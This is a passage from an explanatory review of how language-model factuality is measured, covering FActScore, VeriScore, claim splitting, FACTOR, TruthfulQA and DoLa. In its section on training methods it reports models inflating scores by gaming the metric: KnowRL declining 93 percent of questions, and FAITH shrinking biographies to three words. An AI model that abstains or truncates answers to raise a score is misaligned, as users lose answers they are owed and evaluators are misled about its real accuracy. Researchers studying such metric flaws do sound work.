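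To create training examples, the researchers had the open model Mistral-7B write biographies freely, and GPT-4 split them into claims. Mistral-7B then judged whether each claim was true, and the probability it gave to the word "True" served as its confidence. The researchers removed the claims with the lowest confidence one by one until the rest reached the target precision. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a new text, and the researchers trained Mistral-7B on these texts. They tested the trained model on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows the percentage of biographies that reached each target.

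| | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Asking for higher accuracy did not help without training, and even the trained model missed the target most of the time. It met the 100 percent target more often than the lower ones. A biography with no errors also meets the 80 percent target, so a user who wanted 80 percent would have done better to ask for 100.

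Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gives more information at a given level of precision. This is hard to interpret because they define informativeness in two ways. Their introduction describes it as the number of supported claims, adjusted for length, but their methods section counts all claims, so adding a false claim makes a biography count as more informative.

Leaving out doubtful claims can be very useful to readers, but it changes which facts a model's output includes (the q_i in the formula) without adding to the model's knowledge. A fact-checking score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has gained knowledge or is leaving out more doubtful claims.

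### Five training methods on the same tests

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) showed how misleading precision can be for judging training methods. The study re-created five published methods for making models more factual. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on answers that it or another model wrote beforehand, sorted by measured factuality. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for each.

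The researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setting, but did not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME improved the precision of biographies, but the researchers could not confirm that the model stayed as helpful. FactAlign's published model did better than the model it was trained from, but a version the researchers trained without part of the original data did worse than its starting model. FactGRPO, with about a tenth of the original training, raised biography precision by 1 point, compared with 21 in the original paper. FAITH's gains were about a quarter of those in the closest published comparison.

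KnowRL's score did rise as published, but the rise had little to do with knowledge. KnowRL measured accuracy on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, and left out questions the model declined to answer. On 500 of these questions, Amatya and colleagues found that the score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent after training, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The trained model declined 93 percent of the questions, compared with 10 percent before training. Even when the list of questions is fixed, a model can change which facts count by declining to answer if the score ignores abstentions.

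To compare all five methods fairly, the researchers then applied them to the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested each method on 495 biography prompts and on 253 other requests for factual information, called Alpaca-Fact, and scored the long answers with VeriScore. They also tested each method on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions. A language model graded these short answers. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of supported claims.

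| Model | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | Alpaca-Fact precision | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1 | 12.0 | 61.8 | 3.4 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 10.6 | 62.1 | 3.2 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 11.7 | 59.8 | 3.2 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 11.3 | 58.2 | 3.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 10.1 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | **37.4** | **0.4** | 10.1 | 4.9 | **17.0** |

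FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only 0.4 supported claims per answer. After training on questions with very short answers, the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to three. It also lost about 25 points on TruthfulQA. An evaluator who looked only at biography precision would have picked the model that did worst on TruthfulQA. Here, the number of claims or F1@K would have revealed the problem without a short-answer test. FAITH's F1@K on biographies was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the base model.

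FactGRPO is a more useful case for judging whether the two approaches complement each other. It had the highest F1@K on both long-form benchmarks, so it did well even when detail counted, but it lost 18 points on TruthfulQA. Part of the loss came from declining 37 percent of questions instead of 11 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 47 to 37 percent. On SimpleQA, it declined fewer questions than the base model and got slightly more right. Neither change was visible in the long-form scores.

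Apart from FAITH's very short answers, the only significant improvement over the base model was a small gain in F1@K for FactGRPO's biographies after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims. Whether a method used reinforcement learning made little difference. Amatya and colleagues attribute the poor results to rewards that favour length, format or brevity over factuality. But they trained each method only once, on a fairly small model and often with less computing than its inventors used, so the methods may work better at full scale.

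### Relevance, evidence and other scoring choices

The same study examined how much the scores depend on the evaluator's decisions. VeriScore credits supported claims even if they have nothing to do with the prompt. In one example, a version of the FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, an obscure garden designer. It wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. These facts were easy to state, and nearly all of the model's claims were true, so it earned 0.93 out of a possible 1 on the factuality part of its training reward.

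Such claims appeared in roughly two fifths of the biographies from each model that wrote at length, including the base model. When a language model filtered out the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with 99 percent of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one. Zhao and colleagues did not use this kind of filter because earlier work had found that it removes relevant claims and because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined.

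Changing the source of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. The base model's precision, for example, fell from 35.1 to 14.0 percent. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the base model to above it. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

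This gap is much larger than the small web check by Min and colleagues suggests. But they looked for evidence themselves, whereas the later study used a program that retrieves short passages and can miss the relevant one. A person's own article may also leave out facts that appear elsewhere in Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the actor Lanny Flaherty, whose page does not mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, although the film's page does.

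F1@K also requires the evaluator to choose K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Amatya and colleagues followed the practice of setting K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared, so adding or removing a model can change every other model's score. The base model's biographies scored 0.44 with a K of 5 and 0.33 with a K of 29. When the researchers added one more version of FactGRPO to the group, K for biographies rose from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's only significant improvement was no longer significant. They therefore kept K at 20, which was reasonable, but a result that depends on that choice is weak evidence of progress.

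Scores on short-answer tests also depend on the grader. When a different language model graded the TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the grades changed, and the base model's accuracy rose from 41.6 to 46.6 percent. FactGRPO and FAITH still scored much lower, at 29.4 and 18.6 percent. These large drops therefore appear under both graders, while many of the smaller differences between models appear under only one.

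Results can vary even when the evaluator changes nothing. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Scores also depend on how answers without claims are counted. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10 percent because such answers counted as zero, and it would have been 78 percent without them.

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both thought that 24 of these were not claims. Where the two agreed on a verdict, they confirmed 97 percent of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65 percent of its rejections. VeriScore's precision figures are therefore probably too low. If these rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 40 percent would correspond to a true figure of about 60 percent (0.97 × 40 + 0.35 × 60). This estimate is rough because the sample was not representative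 and the two researchers agreed on only 78 percent of the verdicts about web evidence.

### How the text is split into claims

Precision is the share of claims that are true, so it also depends on what counts as one claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". If an evaluator splits this into four claims, that Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic, only the second and third are true and the sentence scores 50 percent. If the evaluator splits it into two claims, "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic", both contain an error and the sentence scores zero.

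To see how much this matters, the researchers applied several splitting methods to the 6,000 biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore from 24.1 to 35.3 percent. Most of the variation in scores came from one method based on grammatical analysis, which produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil". The methods that prompted a language model to split the text gave averages between 33.0 and 35.3 percent. The finest of these produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but both gave an average of 33.0 percent.

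Average scores are fairly stable with a sensible splitter, but the ranking of models with close scores can change. Alpaca 7B scored higher than Vicuna 7B with the finest splitter (35.0 percent to 32.4) but slightly lower with the coarsest (33.7 percent to 34.0).

Newer splitters still produce different numbers of claims from the same text. In *TriQua* (2026), the number extracted from LongFact answers ranged from 5,198 to 10,686, depending on the method. Splitters can differ in this way without misrepresenting the text, because some divide it more finely than others. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. They found only one that misrepresented the answer and three claims that the model had missed.

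Scores also depend on how the claims are worded. A checker cannot reliably check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" if it does not know which film the claim refers to. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that rewriting each claim to make sense on its own gave an average FActScore almost 13 percent higher than the original 33 percent, with the same number of claims.

Splitting a text too finely can also make the verdicts less accurate. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately a checker judged whether a whole sentence, passage or answer was supported when different methods split it into claims. Accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported texts, was 64.3 percent with FActScore's method, which produced 23 claims per text, 64.7 percent with a method that produced fewer than two, and 71.4 percent with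 the researchers' own method, which produced about eight. Very coarse claims can hide errors. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the coarsest method recognised 94 percent of the supported answers but only 8 percent of the unsupported ones.

Magomere and colleagues also found that FActScore's claims overlap heavily and include trivial ones, such as the statement that a date is a date. Overlapping claims give some facts more weight than others, so the weights q_i in the precision formula depend on the splitter as well as on the model. If a splitter turns one fact into three similar claims, a model that gets the fact right is credited three times.

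### True claims that mislead together

A text can mislead without containing a false claim, so even a perfect splitter and perfect evidence would not catch every false impression. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In the true story, Mike is violent, his partner Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a text mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and the reader is likely to blame the wrong person even though each event happened.

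The MontageLie benchmark was built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o mini wrote a fluent story in the new order. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranged from 80 to 90 percent in the easiest versions to 5 to 15 percent in the hardest. Annotators checked 200 of the misleading stories and found that nearly all had changed the meaning while leaving the events intact.

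A good checker should score the true summaries higher than the misleading ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance, FActScore with GPT-4o mini as the judge got 50.5, which means it could not tell the two kinds apart. The same model did better when it compared the whole summary with the source, but reached only 64.2.

Zheng and colleagues then designed a checker, DoveScore, that takes order into account. It separates events from descriptive facts, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the correct events in the two texts. The score is

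DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

where S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, S_EO measures how well the order matches, and α is the share of all facts that are events. DoveScore reached 65.3, a large improvement on FActScore but barely better than simply having GPT-4o mini read the whole text.

MontageLie tests faithfulness to a supplied document, and a model was instructed to write its misleading stories. It therefore does not measure how often models create such false impressions when they write freely. In a biography, dates would expose many of these errors, but only if the model included them.

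## Contrastive tests on a controlled set of facts

Contrastive tests compare the probabilities a model gives to true and false statements that the evaluator has chosen. FACTOR does this with sentences from real documents. It draws on earlier work with fill-in-the-blank sentences, grammatical minimal pairs and multiple-choice questions.

### Fill-in-the-blank probes

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts from databases into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model passes if it assigns the right word, here "Florence", a higher probability than any other word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. To keep the comparison fair, the vocabulary contains only tokens that all the tested models share. Every answer therefore has to be a single token, which rules out most full names.

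The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as place of death and official language. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words, ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of them. But always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0 percent, so much of BERT's score could come from knowing which answers are common. It did far better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5 percent) than on relations where each side can have several matches (24.3 percent).

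The score also depends on wording. For the political party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first and "Labor", the spelling LAMA required, fifth. LAMA scored this as an error, although the model probably had the right party. Petroni and colleagues found that rephrasing a sentence could also change the result, so they treat the score as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains.

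### Minimal pairs and TruthfulQA

A test can avoid the spelling problem by comparing the right answer with a few chosen alternatives instead of a whole vocabulary. Linguists were already using this approach to study grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-2 passed on 81.5 percent of the pairs, compared with 88.6 percent for individual people.

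The pairing matters because a sentence's probability depends on many things besides grammar. Long sentences, rare words and strange events all lower it. For example, one BLiMP template produced "Sam ran around some glaciers", which people are unlikely to write. But its ungrammatical partner is equally strange, so the strangeness lowers both probabilities and largely cancels out. The method works only if the two sentences match in everything except the feature being tested, so Warstadt and colleagues controlled length and vocabulary.

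Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, applied a similar comparison to factual claims, using their 817 questions on common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The main test has the model write an answer, but there is also a multiple-choice mode, in which the evaluator computes the probability of each reference answer separately. The score for a question is

(total probability of the true answers) / (total probability of all the answers)

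Later papers call this score MC2. They also report MC1, the share of questions on which the best true answer has a higher probability than every false one.

Larger models did worse in the multiple-choice mode. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 12 percent lower than a 125-million-parameter model from the same family, and no model clearly beat random guessing. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its misconceptions. The questions are also deliberately hard. The researchers produced 437 of them by writing questions and discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. TruthfulQA therefore measures how easily a model repeats common falsehoods, not the share of ordinary facts it gets right.

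### How FACTOR builds an example

FACTOR tests more ordinary facts. Muhlgay and colleagues designed it as a four-stage procedure for turning any collection of factual documents into a contrastive test. Each example has a passage, the true sentence that follows it and three false variants of that sentence.

First, a program picks one sentence from each document to be the true sentence, leaving out headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. Everything before that sentence becomes the passage. In the paper's example, the passage describes a man named Donne, who became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The true sentence is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985."

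Second, InstructGPT writes false variants of the sentence. The researchers gave it separate instructions for each of five error types, which they took from earlier work on mistakes in summaries.

| Error type | What is wrong | Change to the Donne sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A person, place or thing | "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu" becomes "the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands" |
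| Predicate | What happened | "became" becomes "declined the position of" |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "1985" becomes "1987" |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "his" and "he" become "her" and "she" |
| Link | How events relate in time or cause | "After" becomes "Before" |

The researchers use simple language tools to select the error types that suit each sentence. A sentence without a date, time or place, for example, gets no circumstance error. InstructGPT has to state each edit before writing the full variant, which encourages it to change as little as possible. It writes several variants in a single request because the researchers found that this produced more variety than separate requests.

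Third, two filters remove unsuitable variants. The first uses a language model trained to recognise contradictions to compare each variant with the true sentence, along with the end of the passage, and keeps the variant only if the probability of a contradiction is above 0.6. The threshold for coreference errors is 0.3, because 0.6 would have removed 87.5 percent of them. The second filter checks fluency with the smallest version of GPT-2 and removes a variant if its mean log-probability is more than 0.2 below that of the true sentence.

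The fluency filter removes variants that read much worse than the original but keeps any that read better. A false sentence can therefore have a stylistic advantage over the true one, for instance because it replaces a rare name with a common one.

Finally, the program selects three of the remaining variants, repeating an error type only if they cover fewer than three types.

### Quality of the three test sets

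Muhlgay and colleagues built three sets this way. Wiki-FACTOR uses Wikipedia articles, News-FACTOR uses Reuters articles, and Expert-FACTOR uses questions and long answers from specialists in fields such as medicine and law. The researchers then checked 954 variants by hand, and the last three columns of the table show percentages of those variants.

| Test set | Examples | False | Fluent | Self-consistent |
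|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | 2,994 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 87.4 |
| News-FACTOR | 1,036 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 87.3 |
| Expert-FACTOR | 236 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 83.8 |

About 2 percent of the variants are not false. Each example has three variants, so if the faulty ones are spread at random, about 7 percent of the Wikipedia examples contain at least one. On those examples, a model can lose a point for giving the highest probability to a sentence that is not wrong.

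A bigger problem is that some false sentences are inconsistent. If a sentence says that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, a model can reject it without knowing anything about the couple, because that order is impossible. The entity variant for Donne has a similar weakness, since it gives him a post that, according to the passage, he had just left.

Some variants are consistent but implausible. In one of the examples that the researchers gave InstructGPT to imitate, a film crew spent a week reinforcing a shop's roof before filming, in case fans got onto it. The false version moves the work to after filming. A model could reject this through common sense, with no knowledge of the film.

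The error types are also unevenly represented. On Wikipedia, 42.8 percent of the checked variants had entity errors, 25.4 percent predicate errors and 24.2 percent circumstance errors, but only 3.2 percent had link errors. FACTOR therefore provides little evidence on whether a model puts events in the right order. Checking claims one at a time also tests this poorly.

### Scoring, and why length matters

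A model gets an example right if the true sentence has the highest mean log-probability of the four. In symbols, the winner is the sentence c with the highest value of

log p(c | t) / |c|

where t is the passage and |c| is the number of tokens in the sentence. FACTOR accuracy is the share of examples in which the true sentence wins.

Each additional token lowers a sentence's probability or leaves it unchanged, so longer sentences would be at a disadvantage without dividing by length. But this division can change which sentence scores highest. Suppose a passage describes an engineer who moved to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, and the false variant has Accra, the capital of Ghana. The model splits "Ouagadougou" into four tokens and treats "Accra" as one. The scores below are invented and omit the full stop.

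| | "He moved to" | City | Total | Tokens | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouagadougou | −1.0, −2.0, −0.5 | −1.8, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −5.7 | 7 | **−0.81** |
| Accra | −1.0, −2.0, −0.5 | −1.7 | **−5.2** | 4 | −1.30 |

Ouagadougou has a higher mean than Accra despite its lower total. Once the model has the first token of "Ouagadougou", the other three are easy to predict, which raises the mean.

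Here the division gives the right answer only by luck. If the engineer had moved to Accra and the model had given the same scores, the division would have turned a correct answer into an error. After "He moved to", this model would write "Accra" with a probability of about 0.18 and "Ouagadougou" with about 0.11. The total is therefore a better guide than the mean to what the model would write, at least when two sentences differ in a single name.

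FACTOR limits the problem by keeping the edits small. The average edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements, is between 2.1 and 2.3 for the news and Wikipedia sets and 4.0 for the expert set. The test most often changes names and dates, which can still differ in their number of tokens. Models also split words into tokens differently, so the same pair of sentences can favour the true sentence under one model and the variant under another.

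Mean log-probability is a common way to correct for length. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) applies it to BLiMP's sentence pairs. But *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) points out that the choice of correction is partly arbitrary and affects how models rank. Evaluators can instead show the model all the options at once, labelled with letters, and compare the probabilities of the letters. This removes the length problem and can change scores greatly. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 64 to 93 percent when it could see all the options.

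Part of that rise came from questions that make little sense when the model is given one option at a time, such as which of several animals has the greatest mass. Borchmann recommends showing the options in most multiple-choice tests, but considers it natural to score them separately when the task is to continue a text. FACTOR is such a task. If the prompt included all four sentences, the test would measure whether the model can pick out the true one, which is less closely related to what it would write.

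*Truth in Contrast* (2026) instead compares a statement placed after openings such as "The following statement is factually true:" with the same statement placed after matching openings that call it false. Because the statement's wording doesn't change, the effects of its length and rarity should largely cancel out.

### Correcting for guessing

With four options, random guessing gives an accuracy of 25 percent. To correct for this, suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the examples and guesses at random on the others. Its accuracy is then

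a = k + (1 − k)/4

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 0.25)/0.75

An accuracy of 58 percent corresponds to a k of 44 percent, and an accuracy of 40 percent to a k of 20 percent. The correction keeps the models in the same order but makes the gaps between them larger. For these two models, the ratio of the higher score to the lower rises from about 1.5 to 2.2.

The formula assumes that a model either knows a fact or has no information at all, but a model that doesn't know the fact can still beat one in four by rejecting inconsistent variants. If these variants are spread at random, rejecting them and guessing among the rest would give about 29 percent on Wiki-FACTOR and 30 percent on Expert-FACTOR. Implausible variants and clues in the passage could raise the score further. A model can also score below 25 percent if the false variants read more naturally than the truth. The corrected score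 therefore helps readers interpret the scale, but it doesn't directly measure the share of facts a model knows.

### The results of 2023

Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 open models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 110 million to 66 billion parameters. None was trained on the documents behind the three sets. The table gives the best score on each set in percent. The margins are 95 percent intervals calculated from the number of examples.

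| | Best model | Accuracy | Margin | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | GPT-NeoX-20B | 58.0 | ±1.8 | 44.0 |
| News-FACTOR | OPT-66B | 68.1 | ±2.8 | 57.5 |
| Expert-FACTOR | OPT-30B | 55.9 | ±6.3 | 41.2 |

Larger models generally did better within each family, unlike in the early results on TruthfulQA. Training data also mattered, since GPT-Neo models did best on Wikipedia and OPT models did best on news. Every model got its own highest score on news. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest this is because a news story covers one event in detail, so the passage gives more help in identifying the true continuation. If so, the News-FACTOR score partly reflects how well a model uses the passage, and comparing it directly with the Wikipedia score would be misleading.

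The researchers also tested whether access to documents helps. Every eight tokens, a search program used the most recent 32 tokens to find a Wikipedia passage and placed it before the text. The search excluded the articles used in the test. Wiki-FACTOR scores rose for all the GPT-Neo and OPT models, but the relative gains were smaller than the perplexity gains that earlier work had found with the same technique. This may be because retrieved text also helps a model predict vocabulary and style, which improves perplexity without making the facts more accurate.

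Perplexity and FACTOR accuracy mostly agreed on which models were better, but not always. OPT-66B had slightly worse perplexity than GPT-J 6B but higher Wiki-FACTOR accuracy (57.7 percent against 53.5), and annotators also found it more accurate. GPT-Neo 2.7B had clearly better perplexity than OPT 2.7B (9.0 against 10.1), but the two were effectively tied on accuracy, at 46.3 and 46.6 percent, a difference of about nine examples.

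### What a fixed set of sentences offers

Every model is tested on the same facts, so an evaluator can compare two models example by example and look at the facts that only one gets right. This is rarely possible with two freely written biographies, which may share few claims.

FACTOR also gives rare facts more weight. Because it takes one sentence from each document, an article on an obscure judge counts as much as one on a film star. The evaluator can choose the documents, so a hospital could build a test from medical texts. Muhlgay and colleagues warn that this may take some work, since they designed their instructions for Wikipedia and not every sentence in an ordinary document states a fact.

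Scoring also takes little compute. Wiki-FACTOR requires calculating the probability of about 12,000 sentences, with no judge and no search for evidence. AI21 Labs, the company behind FACTOR, has published the three sets with a program that scores an open model with a single command. Repeating the test on the same model should give practically the same result, whereas two runs of VeriScore on the same answers often extract different claims. Automatic tools can still make mistakes while building a FACTOR set, but people can check the examples once, and everyone who uses the set later benefits.

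The method also works on models that have only been pretrained. Such a model continues text but often doesn't follow instructions, so it may write something else when asked for a biography. Borchmann notes that comparing the probabilities of given options produces meaningful results even from checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save during pretraining.

However, the evaluator needs the probabilities of text that the model did not write, and companies often don't provide these for their commercial models, so contrastive tests are largely limited to open models. A published test can also become less reliable for newer models. Muhlgay and colleagues could make sure that their 17 models had not been trained on the source documents, but a newer model may have been trained on them or even on the published test files. It could then give a true sentence a higher probability because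 that sentence was in its training data. Building a new set from recent documents would avoid this, and the procedure makes that fairly cheap.

### Decoding methods

Much of the recent use of FACTOR comes from research on decoding methods that aim to make an existing model more factual without further training. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) helped establish FACTOR and TruthfulQA as a pair of tests for this purpose. A language model processes text in a series of layers. DoLa compares the next-token probabilities from the last layer with those from an earlier one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. For instance, when a model completes a sentence about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later layers, so DoLa favours "Olympia".

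DoLa raised the Wiki-FACTOR accuracy of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, from 58.6 to 62.2 percent. The accuracy of LLaMA-65B hardly changed, rising from 72.2 to 72.4 percent.

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) retested DoLa on ten models, along with three variations of their own. The table shows some of the FACTOR scores in percent.

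| Model | Wiki, ordinary | Wiki, DoLa | News, ordinary | News, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | **72.1** | **70.4** | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 | 64.6 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.4 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 46.5 |

DoLa helped most of the models on Wikipedia, but it made Gemma-2-2B much worse. It also lowered LLaMA-65B's score, whereas Chuang and colleagues had found a tiny gain. Sakai and colleagues ran that model at reduced numerical precision, which may explain the difference. Their variations mostly scored within about two points of DoLa. On news, all three methods slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score.

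The models rank very differently in the two ordinary columns. LLaMA-65B is well ahead of Mistral-7B on Wikipedia but 13 points behind on news. The newer models may have been trained on web text that includes the Reuters articles, although the study did not test this. This possibility makes comparisons between older and newer models on News-FACTOR hard to interpret.

Another reason for caution is that DoLa's gains could come from a cutoff on unlikely tokens and not from the comparison between layers. When DoLa generates text, it rules out any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. Ruling out a token in a given sentence would reduce the sentence's probability to zero, so for FACTOR and TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues give such tokens a score of −1000 instead. In a sentence of 20 tokens, one such token lowers the mean score by about 50, while ordinary differences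 between sentences are a small fraction of that. The result may therefore depend mainly on how many of these tokens each sentence contains.

Other decoding studies use the same tests. *LayerCake* (2025) reports scores on Expert-FACTOR for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Expert-FACTOR has 236 examples, so a gain of 3 points means about seven more correct answers. *DHI* (2026) uses TruthfulQA's multiple-choice mode, while *Listen to the Layers* (2026) also has the models write answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly multiple-choice tasks and name free writing as the next step.

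TruthfulQA scores have risen since 2021 but remain modest for models of this size. In Sakai and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6 percent on MC1 with ordinary decoding and 35.6 percent with DoLa. These models are all small or old by the standards of 2026, so their scores don't indicate what the leading models can do.

### Following facts through pretraining

Fixed sets of facts are especially useful for studying how models learn, because researchers can test the same facts repeatedly during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo, a fully open model, in several languages. The more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. This pattern emerged early in training and became stronger over time. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment with several kinds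 of model trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. It measures how recall changes with the number of times a fact has appeared in training, because there may be no single moment when a model learns it.

*Under the Influence* (2026) combines grammatical minimal pairs with BEAR, which tests a model's knowledge of a set of facts by ranking possible completions by the probability the model gives them. The study trains models from scratch to examine how specific training sentences affect what they learn. It includes only facts whose two entities, such as a person and a birthplace, appear together at least ten times in the training text. For each fact the model has learned, it then filters out the training sentences that mention both entities. Fact-checking the model's writing would work poorly here, because a small model trained only on Wikipedia might never mention the fact in question.

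Some papers use the older tests for new purposes. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses LAMA but supplies the relevant evidence in the prompt, so the test measures reading instead of memory. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) reports fact completion alongside FActScore for models that look facts up instead of memorising them. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes comparing the probabilities of right and wrong completions on a large scale, to map what models know across subjects and versions.

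FACTOR's sentences can also help test fact-checkers. A checker needs a component that decides whether one text supports or contradicts another, and testing that component requires statements already labelled true or false. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses FACTOR's news and expert sets for this.

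## Whether preferring the true sentence predicts writing it

Contrastive tests measure how a model ranks finished sentences, but users read text that the model writes. The more often a model ranks the true sentence first but writes something false, the less useful its FACTOR score is as evidence about its writing.

### FACTOR's annotation study

Muhlgay and colleagues examined this link in GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B, which had similar perplexity on Wikipedia text but different FACTOR scores. They took pairs of sentences from Wiki-FACTOR, one true and the other a false variant of it, and identified the one claim that differed. Each model then received the preceding text and the sentence up to the edited words, and continued from there. For example, one variant says that Donne "declined the position of" Chief Justice, while the true sentence says he became Chief Justice, so the model continued from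 "After completing his term, he". Annotators recorded whether the new text agreed with the true claim, contradicted it or did not address it.

For each model, the researchers used 100 pairs that it had ranked correctly and 100 ranked wrongly. They generated three continuations for each pair, or 1,200 in total, and discarded 14.5 percent because the text was badly formed or the variant did not contradict the original. The table shows the results in percent. The last column leaves out neutral texts, which did not address the fact. The "all pairs" rows weight the two groups by how often the model ranked Wiki-FACTOR pairs correctly.

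| Model | Its ranking | Neutral | True | False | True, without neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Right | 62.4 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | Wrong | 48.8 | 5.4 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | All pairs | 59.5 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| OPT-66B | Right | 54.1 | 21.4 | 24.5 | **46.6** |
| OPT-66B | Wrong | 55.1 | 2.1 | 42.8 | **4.6** |
| OPT-66B | All pairs | 54.3 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 38.8 |

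The ranking helps predict whether a model will write a fact correctly. When OPT-66B addressed the fact, it was ten times as likely to state it correctly after a correct ranking as after an incorrect one. For GPT-J 6B, the ratio was about three. But even after a correct ranking, both models wrote false claims more often than true ones. A correct ranking means only that the model ranked the truth above one particular falsehood, and it can produce any other when it writes freely.

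OPT-66B also wrote more accurately overall, as its higher FACTOR score would suggest, but with only two models, chance alone would put them in the right order half the time. The published percentages imply that both models ranked about four fifths of the pairs correctly. The 14-point gap in written accuracy therefore came almost entirely from what the models wrote when they had ranked the pair correctly. If GPT-J 6B had ranked as many pairs correctly as OPT-66B, its written accuracy would have risen by less than a point.

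Some of the figures are based on few texts. If the discarded texts were spread evenly over the groups, OPT-66B's 4.6 percent corresponds to about five true continuations.

More than half of the continuations did not address the fact, even though the prompt stopped just before it. Muhlgay and colleagues see this as a weakness of testing knowledge through generated text. It also means their own result describes only the minority of continuations in which the fact came up.

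### Why a ranking and a text can disagree

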